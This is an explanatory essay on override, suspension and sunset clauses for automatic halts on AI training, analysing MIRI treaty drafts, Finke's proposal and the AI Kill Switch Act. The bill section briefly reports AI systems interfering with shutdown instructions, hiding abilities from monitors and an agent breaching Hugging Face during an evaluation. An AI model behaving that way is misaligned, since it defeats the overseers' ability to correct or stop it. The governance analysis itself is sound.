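# Override and suspension clauses for automatic AI halt rules

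## What an automatic AI halt rule is and how it can be set aside

An automatic, or self-executing, AI halt rule requires the training or deployment of an AI system to stop once a stated condition is met, without any further decision. This condition, called the trigger, may be a test result, such as a model completing a cyberattack without human help, or an amount of computing power used in training. The rule may be part of a statute, a treaty or a company's own safety policy.

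An override is any formal act that sets the halt aside after the trigger has fired. Drafters have four main options: a supermajority override, which requires more votes than a simple majority, for example two thirds; a time-limited suspension, which lifts the halt only until a fixed date; a sunset with a renewal vote, which ends the override unless a new vote extends it; and a reason-giving requirement, which obliges the body to state why it is setting the halt aside. The choice affects who gets the blame and how easily overrides become routine. No AI halt rule with an override clause has a track record, so most of the evidence comes from formal models, experiments and comparable rules in budgets, emergencies, medicine and treaties.

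### Automatic halts, alarm bells and case-by-case halts

In a hypothetical treaty, 15 states each hold one seat on a council. The treaty names a capability, such as carrying out a long AI research project without human help, and sets a size threshold for training runs, measured in arithmetic operations. Once two accredited evaluators report that a model has the capability, all training above the threshold must stop in all 15 states. The council does not meet to approve the halt, because the states agreed to it when they signed the treaty. The Executive Council in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also has 15 seats, but the other details of this example are invented.

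Unlike an automatic halt, a halt ordered case by case requires someone to judge the evidence, issue the order and defend it. Under the MIRI draft, for example, an international agency may order a pause when monitoring turns up worrying capabilities, and the pause lasts until the agency deems the training safe.

An American dispute over congressional pay shows what "no further decision" means in law. Since the Ethics Reform Act of 1989, a formula has set a yearly pay rise for members of Congress, which takes effect unless Congress legislates to stop or change it. The rise also cannot exceed the one for civil servants. The Twenty-seventh Amendment, which the states ratified in 1992, delays any law that changes congressional pay until after the next House election. In a challenge to the yearly rises, a federal court held that the amendment did not delay them, because Congress had in effect voted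 on all future rises when it set up the mechanism. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Salaries of Members of Congress* (2025), the court regarded each rise as a ministerial act and not as new legislation. The same reasoning fits the 15 states, because they made their decision when they signed and the halt only carries it out.

A third arrangement falls between the automatic halt and the case-by-case halt. Its trigger forces a body to consider the question but stops nothing by itself. The legal scholar David Kamin calls this an alarm bell. *Legislating for Good Times and Bad* (Kamin, 2017) examines how the US Congress can keep its laws up to date when it tends to pass a large reform and then leave it alone for years. Congress can write adjustments that happen automatically, set alarm bells that prompt it to act, ease its own voting rules, or give discretion to agencies and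 courts. If the treaty contained an alarm bell, the two evaluators' reports would trigger a council meeting, and training would continue during the discussion.

Kamin favours automatic adjustment in many cases because it is often faster and more predictable than waiting for a legislature, agency or court to use its judgement. But an automatic mechanism can respond only to the kinds of information its drafters planned for. In his example of a carbon price, a statute can issue extra emission permits automatically when permits become too expensive, but it cannot adjust for new research on how sensitive the climate is to carbon. The best reason to have an override is that an AI halt would have the same problem if the evaluators later found a fault in their own test, or if a developer produced a safeguard the drafters had not imagined.

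There is also a constitutional reason. Commitment devices, which tie politicians and their successors to a course of action, cannot bind permanently in a democracy, as Brookings (2016) pointed out. A legislature can repeal its halt rule, and a state can press for an amendment to a treaty or leave it. A rule with no override clause can therefore still be set aside, but only by these slow and drastic means, and an override clause adds a quicker one. A demanding clause restrains nobody if repealing the rule or leaving the treaty is easier. For example, a parliament that needs two thirds of the votes to override its statute, but only half to repeal it, can simply repeal it.

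### The parts of an override clause

An override clause specifies who may start the process, how many votes an override needs, how long it lasts, what reasons the body must give, who reviews those reasons, and what default applies when the override ends. The default is what happens if nobody acts or no agreement can be reached.

It matters who can start an override. If only the council's chair can put one on the agenda, the chair can block it without a vote, but if any single state can, the council may face the question every week. The clause also has to state whether the required fraction applies to all member states or only to those present. Two thirds of the 15 states is ten, but if only ten attend, two thirds of those present is seven, which is less than a majority of the whole council.

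The council may have to give its reasons publicly or confidentially, either before training resumes or some weeks afterwards. A reviewer, perhaps a court or a panel of scientists, might be able to cancel the override or only comment on it. The default determines which side has to find the votes, though it is the part most likely to be overlooked. If the halt returns automatically, the states that want to train must assemble a majority again, whereas if the override stands until someone revokes it, the states that want the halt back must assemble one.

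Each of the four designs puts its weight on different parts:

| Design | What it fixes | A version for the 15-state council | If nobody acts afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermajority override | Number of votes | Ten states must agree to lift the halt | Training continues |
| Time-limited suspension | Duration | Eight states may lift the halt for 90 days | The halt returns on day 91 |
| Sunset and renewal vote | Duration, and the vote that extends it | Eight states may lift the halt for a year, and eight may renew the override | The halt returns after a year |
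| Reason-giving requirement | Reasons and their reader | Eight states may lift the halt once they publish a written justification | Training continues |

The suspension and the sunset look similar in the table, and either can turn into the other. The difference is that only the sunset includes a renewal vote. A strict suspension ends on its date, and the clause provides no way to extend it. But if the council may pass a new suspension on day 91, it effectively has a renewal vote.

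Drafters can also attach a sunset to the halt rule instead of the override. This reverses the effect, because the halt ends and training resumes if the states cannot agree on renewal. Kamin counts expiring legislation among the alarm bells, since the approaching date pushes a legislature to take the matter up again.

A clause can combine designs. The treaty could let ten states lift the halt for 90 days, require them to publish their reasons within a week, and allow one renewal by twelve votes. When such a combination succeeds or fails, it is hard to tell which part was responsible. This problem affects most of the real rules that provide evidence.

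### Why politicians bind themselves

A government might want an automatic halt because it helps ministers avoid blame, even though discretion would let them take credit for stopping a dangerous training run or approving a safe one. The political scientist R. Kent Weaver gave the best-known account of this motive in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986). He argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about earning credit for popular ones, because voters have a negativity bias, meaning they are more sensitive to real or potential losses than to gains.

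This can make discretion unattractive. Suppose, for illustration, that a minister expects a case-by-case decision to bring either credit or an equal amount of blame, and that voters weigh blame twice as heavily. The power to decide is then worth having only if the chance of credit is above two thirds, so at even odds the minister is better off without it.

Weaver listed several strategies that politicians adopt for this reason. They keep awkward questions off the agenda, find scapegoats, pass the buck, or join the popular side once it is clear which side that is. They also give up discretion, even where it offers good chances to claim credit. An automatic halt rule would support at least two of these strategies, because it removes a contentious vote and lets a minister attribute the halt to the treaty.

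Weaver's main test was the indexation of public spending, in which benefits rise automatically with inflation. In *Automatic Government*, Weaver (1988) noted that programmes making up more than a third of the US federal budget had indexing provisions, although legislators could have claimed credit with voters by passing popular increases in election years. He followed the debates over social security, food stamps, congressional pay, dairy price supports, the minimum wage and income tax brackets. He concluded that legislators often gave up the credit because avoiding blame for unpopular decisions and outcomes mattered more to them. The effects of indexing varied considerably between programmes, so the theory is better at explaining why politicians adopt automatic rules than at predicting what the rules will do.

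In *Setting and Firing Policy Triggers* (1989), Weaver extended the argument from indexation to triggers in general, where a number sets off a policy directly instead of just informing a debate. He argued that politicians were using more triggers to reduce conflict, bind their successors and avoid blame, not only from a technocratic wish to save work, and that these political motives shaped which triggers they chose. In his view, triggers often made policy harmfully rigid and made the statistics themselves political. For an AI halt, the equivalent of the statistic is the evaluators' report. If no council member can stop the halt once two reports are in, a state or company that wants to go on training has a strong reason to put pressure on the evaluators.

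All of this evidence concerns elected politicians in one country, mostly making decisions about money. Delegates to a treaty council answer to governments and only indirectly to voters, and the costs of a halt on AI training would fall first on a few large companies. Weaver's reasoning plausibly applies to an AI halt too, but his evidence does not show that it does.

Members who accepted an automatic halt rule to avoid blame get part of that blame back if the rule has an override clause, however they vote and even if they never vote. Suppose a halt has left one member state's largest data centre idle for a month. Without an override clause, the state's delegate can answer complaints by saying that the treaty leaves no choice, but with one, the data centre's owner can ask why the delegate has not called for a vote. If a vote is held and the override gets only nine of the ten votes it needs,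 the six states that withheld theirs can be blamed for keeping the halt in place. If it passes and the model does serious harm, the ten states that voted for it have to answer for that.

How they would respond is less clear. Some might refuse every override and keep pointing to the treaty. Others might grant overrides readily, because firms that lose money from a halt know it and can complain at once, while the future victims of an unsafe model don't yet know who they are. Members could also look for a way to override without a visible vote. Weaver's theory is compatible with all three responses, so comparing the designs requires evidence on how people assign blame and how officials have used real clauses.

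### Responsibility and the override rate

Two tests help compare the designs. One is responsibility, meaning whom people blame for the halt, for the override, and for harm that follows an override. The blame can fall on different parties. A company might blame the evaluators for the halt, an opposition party might blame the government for voting to lift it, and after an accident the public might blame the developer and forget the vote. Legal responsibility is separate, since a person can be blamed without being liable. Blame avoidance here means choosing a procedure because it keeps the chooser from being held responsible for an unpopular result.

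The other test is the override rate, the share of triggered halts that a body sets aside. Normalisation is the process by which an override meant for exceptional cases becomes the usual response to the trigger. Congressional pay, one of Weaver's six cases, has a long record of overrides, though there the automatic rule raises pay and the override stops the rise. By the Congressional Research Service's count, Congress accepted 13 of the rises scheduled from 1991 to 2025 and denied 22, an override rate of 63%. It denied 6 of the 19 scheduled up to January 2009 and all 16 since then, and the salary has stayed at $174,000.

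The clause lets Congress deny a rise by ordinary law, without a supermajority or stated reasons, and members usually put the denial into a large spending bill. They held no separate vote on denying the rises due in 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2020. Later the freeze began to continue by default. In December 2024 a stopgap spending law extended it simply because the law's text did not remove the relevant words. A rival bill that would have removed them did not get past committee. The formula was still law, but a member who wanted it to operate now had to act to remove the freeze.

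The case is a limited guide to AI. Stopping a pay rise is politically safe because members would have to defend a rise that benefits them, whereas lifting a halt on AI training could well be politically risky. The record also consists of bills and votes, which do not reveal motives, so the claim that members were avoiding blame is an inference from Weaver's theory, though a natural one. The case does establish that an automatic rule can remain in force for years while its override becomes routine.

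A high override rate does not always mean normalisation, because a badly chosen trigger may fire when no sensible body would want a halt. A low rate can be more seriously misleading, because officials can avoid a halt without an override by declining to declare that the trigger condition holds or by changing its definition. In the invented treaty, the second evaluator might delay its report, or the council might redefine the named capability so that the latest model no longer has it.

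Suppose 20 models reach the capability over some years. The evaluators report ten of them, and the council overrides the halt once. Large-scale training therefore continues after 11 of the 20 models reach the capability, ten times because nobody declared the trigger met and once because of a vote. The override rate is only 10%, which makes the treaty appear stricter than it is. Anyone who judges an override clause by its rate also needs to know how often the condition was met but not reported, which is much harder to find out than the result of a vote.

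## What AI treaty drafts and bills say about lifting a halt

People who draft AI treaties have worked mainly on how to restrict training. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that how to weaken or end such an agreement has received little attention. The drafts contain ways to lift a halt, mostly in clauses on exemptions, definitions, amendment and withdrawal. Some of these are much easier to use than others.

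### Pause orders and exemptions in the MIRI drafts

MIRI's draft treaty bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, so exceeding that size automatically triggers a halt. A state that discovers a larger run must stop and report it, and the run may resume only if a new body, the International Superintelligence Agency, approves. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations are legal, but states must report them beforehand, and the agency can pause them.

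Under the draft, the agency that orders a pause also decides when it ends. The draft doesn't require a vote, a deadline or published reasons, and it doesn't specify whether the agency's staff or its 15-member Executive Council makes the decision. If an official lets a run restart and an accident follows, the public could blame that official, while an official who keeps the pause going faces only the developer's complaints. Weaver's account of blame avoidance therefore predicts that officials would be slow to lift a pause, but no such agency exists on which to test this.

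A proposed run counts as approved if the agency does not respond to a report within 30 days, although the agency can extend this period as often as it likes and a state can appeal against excessive delay. A pause already in force, however, continues if the agency does not respond.

The draft also contains a supermajority override. The Executive Council can, by a two-thirds vote, exempt activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology from the size limit if the agency's director-general deems them safe. An exemption can permit a run above 10²⁴ operations under the agency's supervision. It has no expiry date, and the Council does not have to explain it. If two-thirds means two-thirds of the whole Council, ten members must agree. However, the article on voting procedure reserves the two-thirds vote for appointing or recalling the director-general and requires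 only a majority for all other decisions, so eight states that wanted an exemption could argue that they had enough votes.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a later MIRI text, keeps the pause order but changes who controls it. Its Executive Council, initially the United States and China, acts only by consensus, and each member can veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement. Read literally, this lets either government cancel a pause order alone, without the broad agreement that a supermajority override requires. It also lets either government block the decision to end a pause.

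In this version, the technical body grants exemptions unless the United States or China objects, and they no longer need the approval of two thirds of the Council. New runs above 10²² operations now need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, whereas previously a lack of objection was enough.

### Raising the limit instead of lifting the halt

Under the draft treaty, the Council needs fewer votes to raise the size limit for everyone than to exempt a single project. The director-general proposes a new limit, and the Council has 24 hours to reach consensus. If it doesn't, a majority of the members present and voting can approve the limit. The quorum is ten, so if everyone present votes, the change needs six votes at the smallest valid meeting and eight when all members attend.

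DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the limit. For a company to get an exemption to train a new model of that size, the director-general must deem the activity safe and ten members must vote in favour. The director-general could instead propose raising the limit to 10²⁵, which requires six to eight votes and no finding of safety. The higher limit would make the company's training run legal, along with every other run of up to ten times the old limit.

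The power to redefine the threshold therefore works as an override, even though it is not called one. It is broader than the exemption and less visible. Council members could defend the vote as a technical correction without naming the company that benefits, and a count of overrides would not include it.

The director-general restrains this power somewhat. Eight members who want a higher limit cannot propose one, and they need ten votes to recall a director-general who refuses to do so. The draft also requires a formal amendment for any fundamental change to an article's purpose or to the voting rules. A third of the member states must support an amendment before the others consider it, and a single state can then block it. The draft provides no test for distinguishing a technical change from a fundamental one, though one could argue that a limit too high for any realistic run to reach defeats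 the purpose of the ban and so needs an amendment.

A good reason to keep the computation limit flexible is that it may have to come down quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, after two years a run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model that had previously needed nine times as many. Their agreement restricts the research behind these improvements, but they expect some progress to continue anyway.

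Both drafts let the director-general change the limit immediately where delay poses a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Training runs stopped by an emergency cut may therefore restart on day 31 if the Council does nothing. In the draft treaty, a majority can keep the cut in force, but in the later version either the United States or China can end it by withholding consent.

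The wording allows emergency increases as well as cuts if the director-general can show that leaving the limit unchanged poses a security risk. Neither draft sets different rules for raising and lowering the limit. A treaty could, for example, let a majority lower it but require two thirds to raise it. The later version relies on consensus for both, which Scher and colleagues argue protects the limits from short-term pressure.

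Requiring consensus between two governments offers little protection when both want to resume training. The two can also amend the whole agreement between themselves, while the other member states can only make recommendations. The Council must send each proposed amendment to all member states and explain the reasons for it and its expected effects, but it doesn't have to do this when it only changes the size limit.

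### A five-year limit with conditions to follow

In their paper, Scher and colleagues suggest when the restrictions might end. The conditions could include a research field with a record of solving alignment problems over several years (alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under international monitoring. They leave the details open, and their proposed agreement has no fixed term.

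Finke proposes a procedure for settling such conditions later. He assumes that the NATO countries and China sign a limit on training computation and have no technical way to shut down each other's chips. Their main reason to comply would then be that a violation would damage their reputation.

The limit would apply for five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. These must address AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The signatories would then have to agree to the conditions. If they did, the limit could rise in steps as the organisation found that the conditions were met. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. A signatory could also withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

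This amounts to a sunset on the halt, because the limit ends unless the signatories agree on conditions or an extension. A government that wants to resume training only has to withhold its consent, and each government can blame the others for the failed talks. If unanimity looks unlikely, Finke suggests requiring consent from only a chosen subset of signatories, so that a single government outside the subset could not block the next phase.

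Blame falls differently when a limit is lifted under agreed conditions. Once governments have accepted the conditions, the organisation's finding that they are met lifts the limit. A minister can then blame the organisation for the decision, just as a minister under an automatic halt can blame the treaty.

Finke compared seven types of condition by four criteria. He considers accuracy the most important, meaning that the condition tracks the real risk even when companies try to satisfy it on paper. Next is how much sovereignty the condition leaves to the signatories, followed by verifiability, meaning that everyone can tell when it holds, and then whether earlier treaties provide a good precedent. The ratings are his own judgements.

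| Type of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No harmful incidents involving AI | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global project to develop AI | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| No condition for relaxing the limit | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
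| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Conditions specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

His proposal combines the fixed time limit, withdrawal and later specification. The first two rate low for accuracy, the criterion he values most. Later specification has no rating because its accuracy depends on conditions that nobody has written yet. He also points out that with a fixed date, developers who expect the agreement to lapse can prepare for a burst of training, and lobbyists know when to concentrate their efforts.

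Progress in preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to cope with the effects of AI, is the only type with a high rating for accuracy. Finke discusses several versions, including approval by an expert council and mathematical proof that a system meets safety requirements, but recommends none. One of his examples shows how a test could mislead. Testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relaxed a limit based on the first result would have relied on a safeguard that soon failed.

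Finke models the idea of leaving details for later on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. The convention committed states mainly to research, and the Montreal Protocol added binding restrictions two years later. Finke reverses that order, with restrictions first and the conditions for lifting them later, because AI develops much faster than ozone depletion did.

### Withdrawal as an override

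Under both MIRI drafts, a state that cannot get a halt lifted may still withdraw from the treaty if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. No other member has a vote on this decision. The state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or hand them over to international control. After it leaves, the other states may still use sanctions, cyberattacks or military force to stop it from developing superintelligence.

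These terms would make withdrawal a poor way to resume training, because they require the departing state to give up the hardware it would need. But a government that is ready to leave may refuse to hand anything over. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing North Korea, which left the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions.

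Finke bases the four-month notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so a signatory that gave notice when building began would be free to train by the time the data centre was ready. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, 28% had notice periods of about four months or less. If no outside country could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

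Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can withdraw from a treaty that has no withdrawal clause if all parties consent, if the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or if the nature of the treaty implies it. It can also appeal to a fundamental change of circumstances, within narrow limits. Finke thinks a likely ground for such an appeal is that a country outside the treaty is getting close to more advanced AI than the signatories have.

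Few states have used the withdrawal clauses in the arms-control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed, but some of those that did were essential to the treaty. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, when the only other party was Russia, as successor to the Soviet Union. The United States is also the only country to have invoked the withdrawal clause of the Paris climate agreement, which it has done twice. Japan gave notice under the Washington Naval Treaty, whose terms let one state's notice end the treaty for all. No party has withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention or the ozone treaties. An AI agreement would be more like the missile treaty than these, since it would depend on the United States and China.

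When a government withdraws from a treaty, it is clear who is responsible, because that government has to announce the decision and usually has to give a reason. In 2001 President George W. Bush publicly argued that the missile treaty hindered American defence against terrorists and rogue states. A government that doesn't want to defend its decision in public may get the same result by threatening to leave, if the other members then agree to raise the limit. The official record would show only that the limit changed.

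Technical controls could make leaving an agreement less attractive. Scher and colleagues describe shutdown switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chip clusters. They also describe chips that work only while several governments keep renewing a licence. These chips halt by default, so a departing state's chips would stop working if the others withheld approval. A third option is to place the main data centres in other countries, which could seize or destroy them. With such controls, a state could be released from its legal duties by a vote and still lack working chips. A state might refuse the controls because they would give the other government a weapon against its computing industry. The draft agreement includes none of them and relies on milder deterrents.

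### The US shutdown bill and the FRONTIER Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give a single official the power to order a halt. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

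The bill applies to companies that offer others access to an AI system, if the system cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security may order the company to restrict the system or shut it down. These incidents include interference with a shutdown instruction, a system hiding its abilities from monitors, a loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but does not need their agreement.

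This halt is discretionary, so the Secretary may do nothing even when an incident has clearly occurred, and no override is then needed. The sponsors' announcement, Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026), describes a power over systems that can cause catastrophic harm. The emergency clause is narrower because the Secretary must first determine that an incident has happened.

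The bill does not count incidents that occur during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast points out that this exclusion matters for the breach that preceded the bill, in which an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The breach began inside an internal evaluation and involved an unreleased OpenAI model.

The bill sets no end date for an order and has no clause on lifting one. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and the request is treated as refused if the Secretary doesn't respond. The company can also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. A company that repairs its system in the fourth month has missed both deadlines, so it has no formal procedure for getting the order lifted and depends on the Secretary's goodwill. The Secretary has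 a reason to refuse, because whoever lifts the order would be the obvious person to blame for a second incident.

The Secretary must report to Congress on the incident, the order and the company concerned, but need not report when lifting a halt or deciding against one. The Secretary must also update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, and may consider any factor that seems relevant. The definition of an incident is not part of this yearly update. Raising the revenue threshold could therefore exempt a company from future orders without any decision about its safety. The bill does not settle what would then happen to an order already in force.

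A very large company might also disobey an emergency order and pay the penalty, which is at most $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. That maximum would ruin a company at the bill's revenue threshold, which earns about $1.4 million a day from its system. A company with more than $7.3 billion in yearly revenue from its system would take in more than the penalty, but it would still risk a court order, since the Secretary can refer the case to the Attorney General.

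As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Depending on how courts read it, this prohibition might cover a state law that halts deployment after a failed audit. Federal law would then set the halt aside without a vote on the particular case. On 19 November 2026 Trahan published an outline that would preserve more protective state laws, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no bill text had followed.

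### The designs missing from these texts

The table lists the routes by which each text lets a halt end. The last column gives the result if nobody takes a decision.

| Text and route | Start of the halt | Who can end it | Vote | Duration | Reasons required | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI treaty: ending a pause order | Discretionary | The agency | None specified | Pause lasts until the agency deems the run safe | None | Pause continues |
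| MIRI treaty: exemption from the size limit | Automatic | Executive Council, if the director-general deems the activity safe | Two thirds | No end date | None | Limit stays |
| MIRI treaty: higher size limit | Automatic | Executive Council, on the director-general's proposal | Majority of those voting | No end date | None | Limit stays |
| MIRI treaty: emergency cut in the limit | Discretionary | Executive Council, by not approving it | Majority needed to keep it | 30 days | None | Old limit returns |
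| MIRI treaty: emergency increase in the limit | Automatic | Director-general | None at first, then a majority to keep it | 30 days unless the Council approves it | None, but delay must pose a security risk | Old limit returns |
| Scher and colleagues: ending a pause order | Discretionary | Technical body, or the United States or China by veto | None, or one veto | Pause lasts until the body deems the run safe | None | Pause continues |
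| Scher and colleagues: higher size limit | Automatic | United States and China | Consensus | No end date | Only for a formal amendment | Limit stays |
| Finke: end of the five-year term | Automatic | Signatories | Agreement needed to extend | Five years, then two more | None specified | Limit ends |
| AI Kill Switch Act: ending a shutdown order | Discretionary | Secretary of Homeland Security or a court | None in Congress | No end date | For the order, not for lifting it | Order stands |
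| Withdrawal from a treaty | Either | The departing state | None | Permanent, after 12 months' notice (four in Finke) | Extraordinary events | State remains bound |

Two of the four designs, the time-limited suspension and the sunset with a renewal vote, appear only as a side effect of the director-general's emergency power in the two MIRI drafts. If delay posed a security risk, the director-general could raise the limit for 30 days to allow larger runs. The old limit would then return automatically unless the Council voted to keep the increase. The emergency cut and Finke's five-year term also have sunsets, but these end restrictions, so training can resume if no one acts. A supermajority override appears once, in the draft treaty's exemptions, and the Council can avoid the supermajority requirement by raising the limit.

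None of the texts requires a body that lifts a halt on a particular run or system to explain why. Under the draft treaty, the agency can let a paused training run restart without publishing anything. The treaty does require a state that attacks another state's AI facilities to publicly state the attack's purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping.

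## What formal models say about when an override is worth having

Economists treat allowing an override as a trade-off between credibility and flexibility. A halt rule is credible if companies and governments expect it to hold once the trigger fires, and that expectation changes what they do beforehand. A company that expects a quick override will build the data centre for a run above the limit, and a rival state that expects one will keep its own programme ready. Flexibility is the ability to lift a halt that turns out to be a mistake. An override clause adds flexibility but usually makes the rule less credible.

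Much of the theory comes from monetary policy. A government that promises low inflation has a reason to break the promise later, because unexpected inflation temporarily raises employment. Firms and workers expect this and write higher inflation into their contracts, so inflation rises but employment doesn't. A strict rule removes the temptation but limits what the government can do in a severe recession.

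Strict commitments can also deter governments. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, argued that a stronger commitment to an exchange rate rule raises the penalty for deviating from it, and that this penalty is a key reason policymakers are reluctant to make strong commitments. States could likewise respond to a halt rule with no override by refusing to sign or by insisting on a trigger that hardly ever fires.

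### What an override should cost

Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model of a central bank is a standard example of a rule that a government can override if it accepts a penalty. The government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, and sets the penalty it will bear for overruling the banker. Firms and workers then form their expectations, a shock hits the economy and the banker responds. After a small shock, overruling the banker isn't worth the penalty, so inflation stays low as promised. After an extreme shock it would be, so the banker gives way just enough to avoid being overruled. The promise of low inflation is therefore credible in ordinary years, but policy can still adjust to extreme shocks. Lohmann showed that this is better than making the same banker fully independent.

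In this model the override clause works without anyone using it, because the central banker bends to avoid being overridden. An automatic halt can't bend, since its trigger either fires or doesn't. The nearest equivalent is an evaluator who reads a borderline test result leniently, expecting the council to override the halt anyway. The threat of an override would then keep the trigger from firing, and the official record would show no overrides.

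In one model of trade treaties, governments do use the clause. Most trade treaties contain an escape clause, which lets a country suspend a concession without breaking the treaty. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) modeled two identical countries trading one good. In each period, firms press their government for protection with unpredictable strength. The government can then keep its trade barriers low, raise them for one period and pay a penalty, or raise them without paying, which permanently ends cooperation between the two countries.

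The government keeps to the treaty if its gain from raising its barriers, *B*, is less than the penalty, *k*. If *B* is greater, it raises them, pays the penalty and returns to the treaty in the next period. This works only while *k* is no higher than a ceiling, *K*, at which the government would be equally happy to pay or to leave for good. Above *K*, no government uses the clause, and the first severe shock ends the agreement. If the penalty is very low, the treaty survives, but governments use the clause so often that they cooperate little.

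In an invented example, a halt causes the states that want to train a loss that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and they would lose 90 by leaving the treaty. If they would lose 80 by overriding a halt, they override the 20% of halts that would cause a bigger loss, and they never leave. If they would lose 10 by overriding, they override 90% of halts. If they would lose 95, they never override, because they would lose less by leaving, and they leave the treaty in response to the 10% of halts that would cause a loss above 90.

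Rosendorff and Milner found that the largest penalty governments will accept for using an override, rather than leave the treaty, falls when they care less about future cooperation. A state that expects one training run to give it a decisive lead has little reason to value its place in the treaty afterwards, so it would leave rather than accept a large penalty. The treaty would have to set low penalties to keep that state in, even though overrides with low penalties do the most damage during a race.

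The penalty also has to be visible, so that the other country knows the escape was temporary. The government accepts the penalty to preserve its reputation, so no outside force needs to impose it. The treaty body only has to report whether the government has complied. The 15-state council could require the states that lift a halt to fund extra inspections or give up some computing capacity. Making the vote difficult to win would not by itself compensate the states that bear the risk.

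If using an override is too burdensome, governments may turn to other routes, so the burden only matters if the alternatives are at least as burdensome. Rosendorff and Milner report that governments invoked the escape clause in the main postwar trade agreement only 150 times from 1950 to 1994, but its anti-dumping clause more than 2,000 times after 1970. Governments that used the escape clause usually had to compensate the exporting country or accept retaliation, while those that imposed anti-dumping duties did not. Under the MIRI draft treaty, raising the size limit for everyone could be an easier route than an exemption because it needs fewer votes.

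Arms control agreements rarely have escape clauses, although many allow withdrawal. Rosendorff and Milner think this is because domestic pressure is more predictable in arms control than in trade, since the most important group affected is often the military, which may take part in the negotiations. On that reasoning, an AI halt would resemble a trade treaty, because it would hit companies whose losses and lobbying power could change quickly. But escape clauses may also be rare in arms control because the effects of using them are harder to reverse. A country can lower a tariff again the next year, while a state that builds a weapon or trains a dangerous model during a temporary escape still has it afterwards.

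### When each use makes the next one cheaper

In Rosendorff and Milner's model, the penalty stays the same however often governments incur it. In practice it may shrink, for example because a precedent makes the next override easier to justify or because the press loses interest. Suppose the penalty starts at 80 and falls by a tenth with each override. After five overrides it is about 47, and the states override 53% of halts instead of 20%, even though the halts are no more harmful or mistaken than before.

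Whether the clause is still worth having depends on how much overrides harm others. In the table, each override exposes the remaining states to a risk worth 80. The payment goes to those states, so it cancels out when all the losses are added up. Without an override clause, the average loss is 50 per halt.

| Overrides so far | Cost of the next override | Share of halts overridden | Average loss per halt, all states |
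|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20% | 48.0 |
| 1 | 72 | 28% | 48.3 |
| 2 | 65 | 35% | 49.2 |
| 3 | 58 | 42% | 50.4 |
| 5 | 47 | 53% | 53.4 |

The clause starts out slightly better than no clause and becomes worse after the third use. On average, the fifth override comes after about 16 triggered halts, and the tenth after only eight more. A council that reviewed its clause after a fixed number of years might therefore notice the change late.

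Drafters could make each override cost more than the last. If the cost rose by a tenth each time, it would go from 80 to 88 and then to about 97. Leaving the treaty costs 90 in the earlier example, so states facing a severe halt after the second override would leave rather than override again. Raising the cost is safe only while it stays below the cost of leaving, which the drafters would have to guess.

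### Paying to check the reason

A heavy penalty for overriding a halt discourages overrides even when the halt is plainly a mistake. Alternatively, a developer or state could give its reason for an override, and someone could check it. *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2020) models a principal who sets limits for a better-informed agent. The agent always wants to go further than the principal would like, and the principal can pay to find out whether the agent's claim is true.

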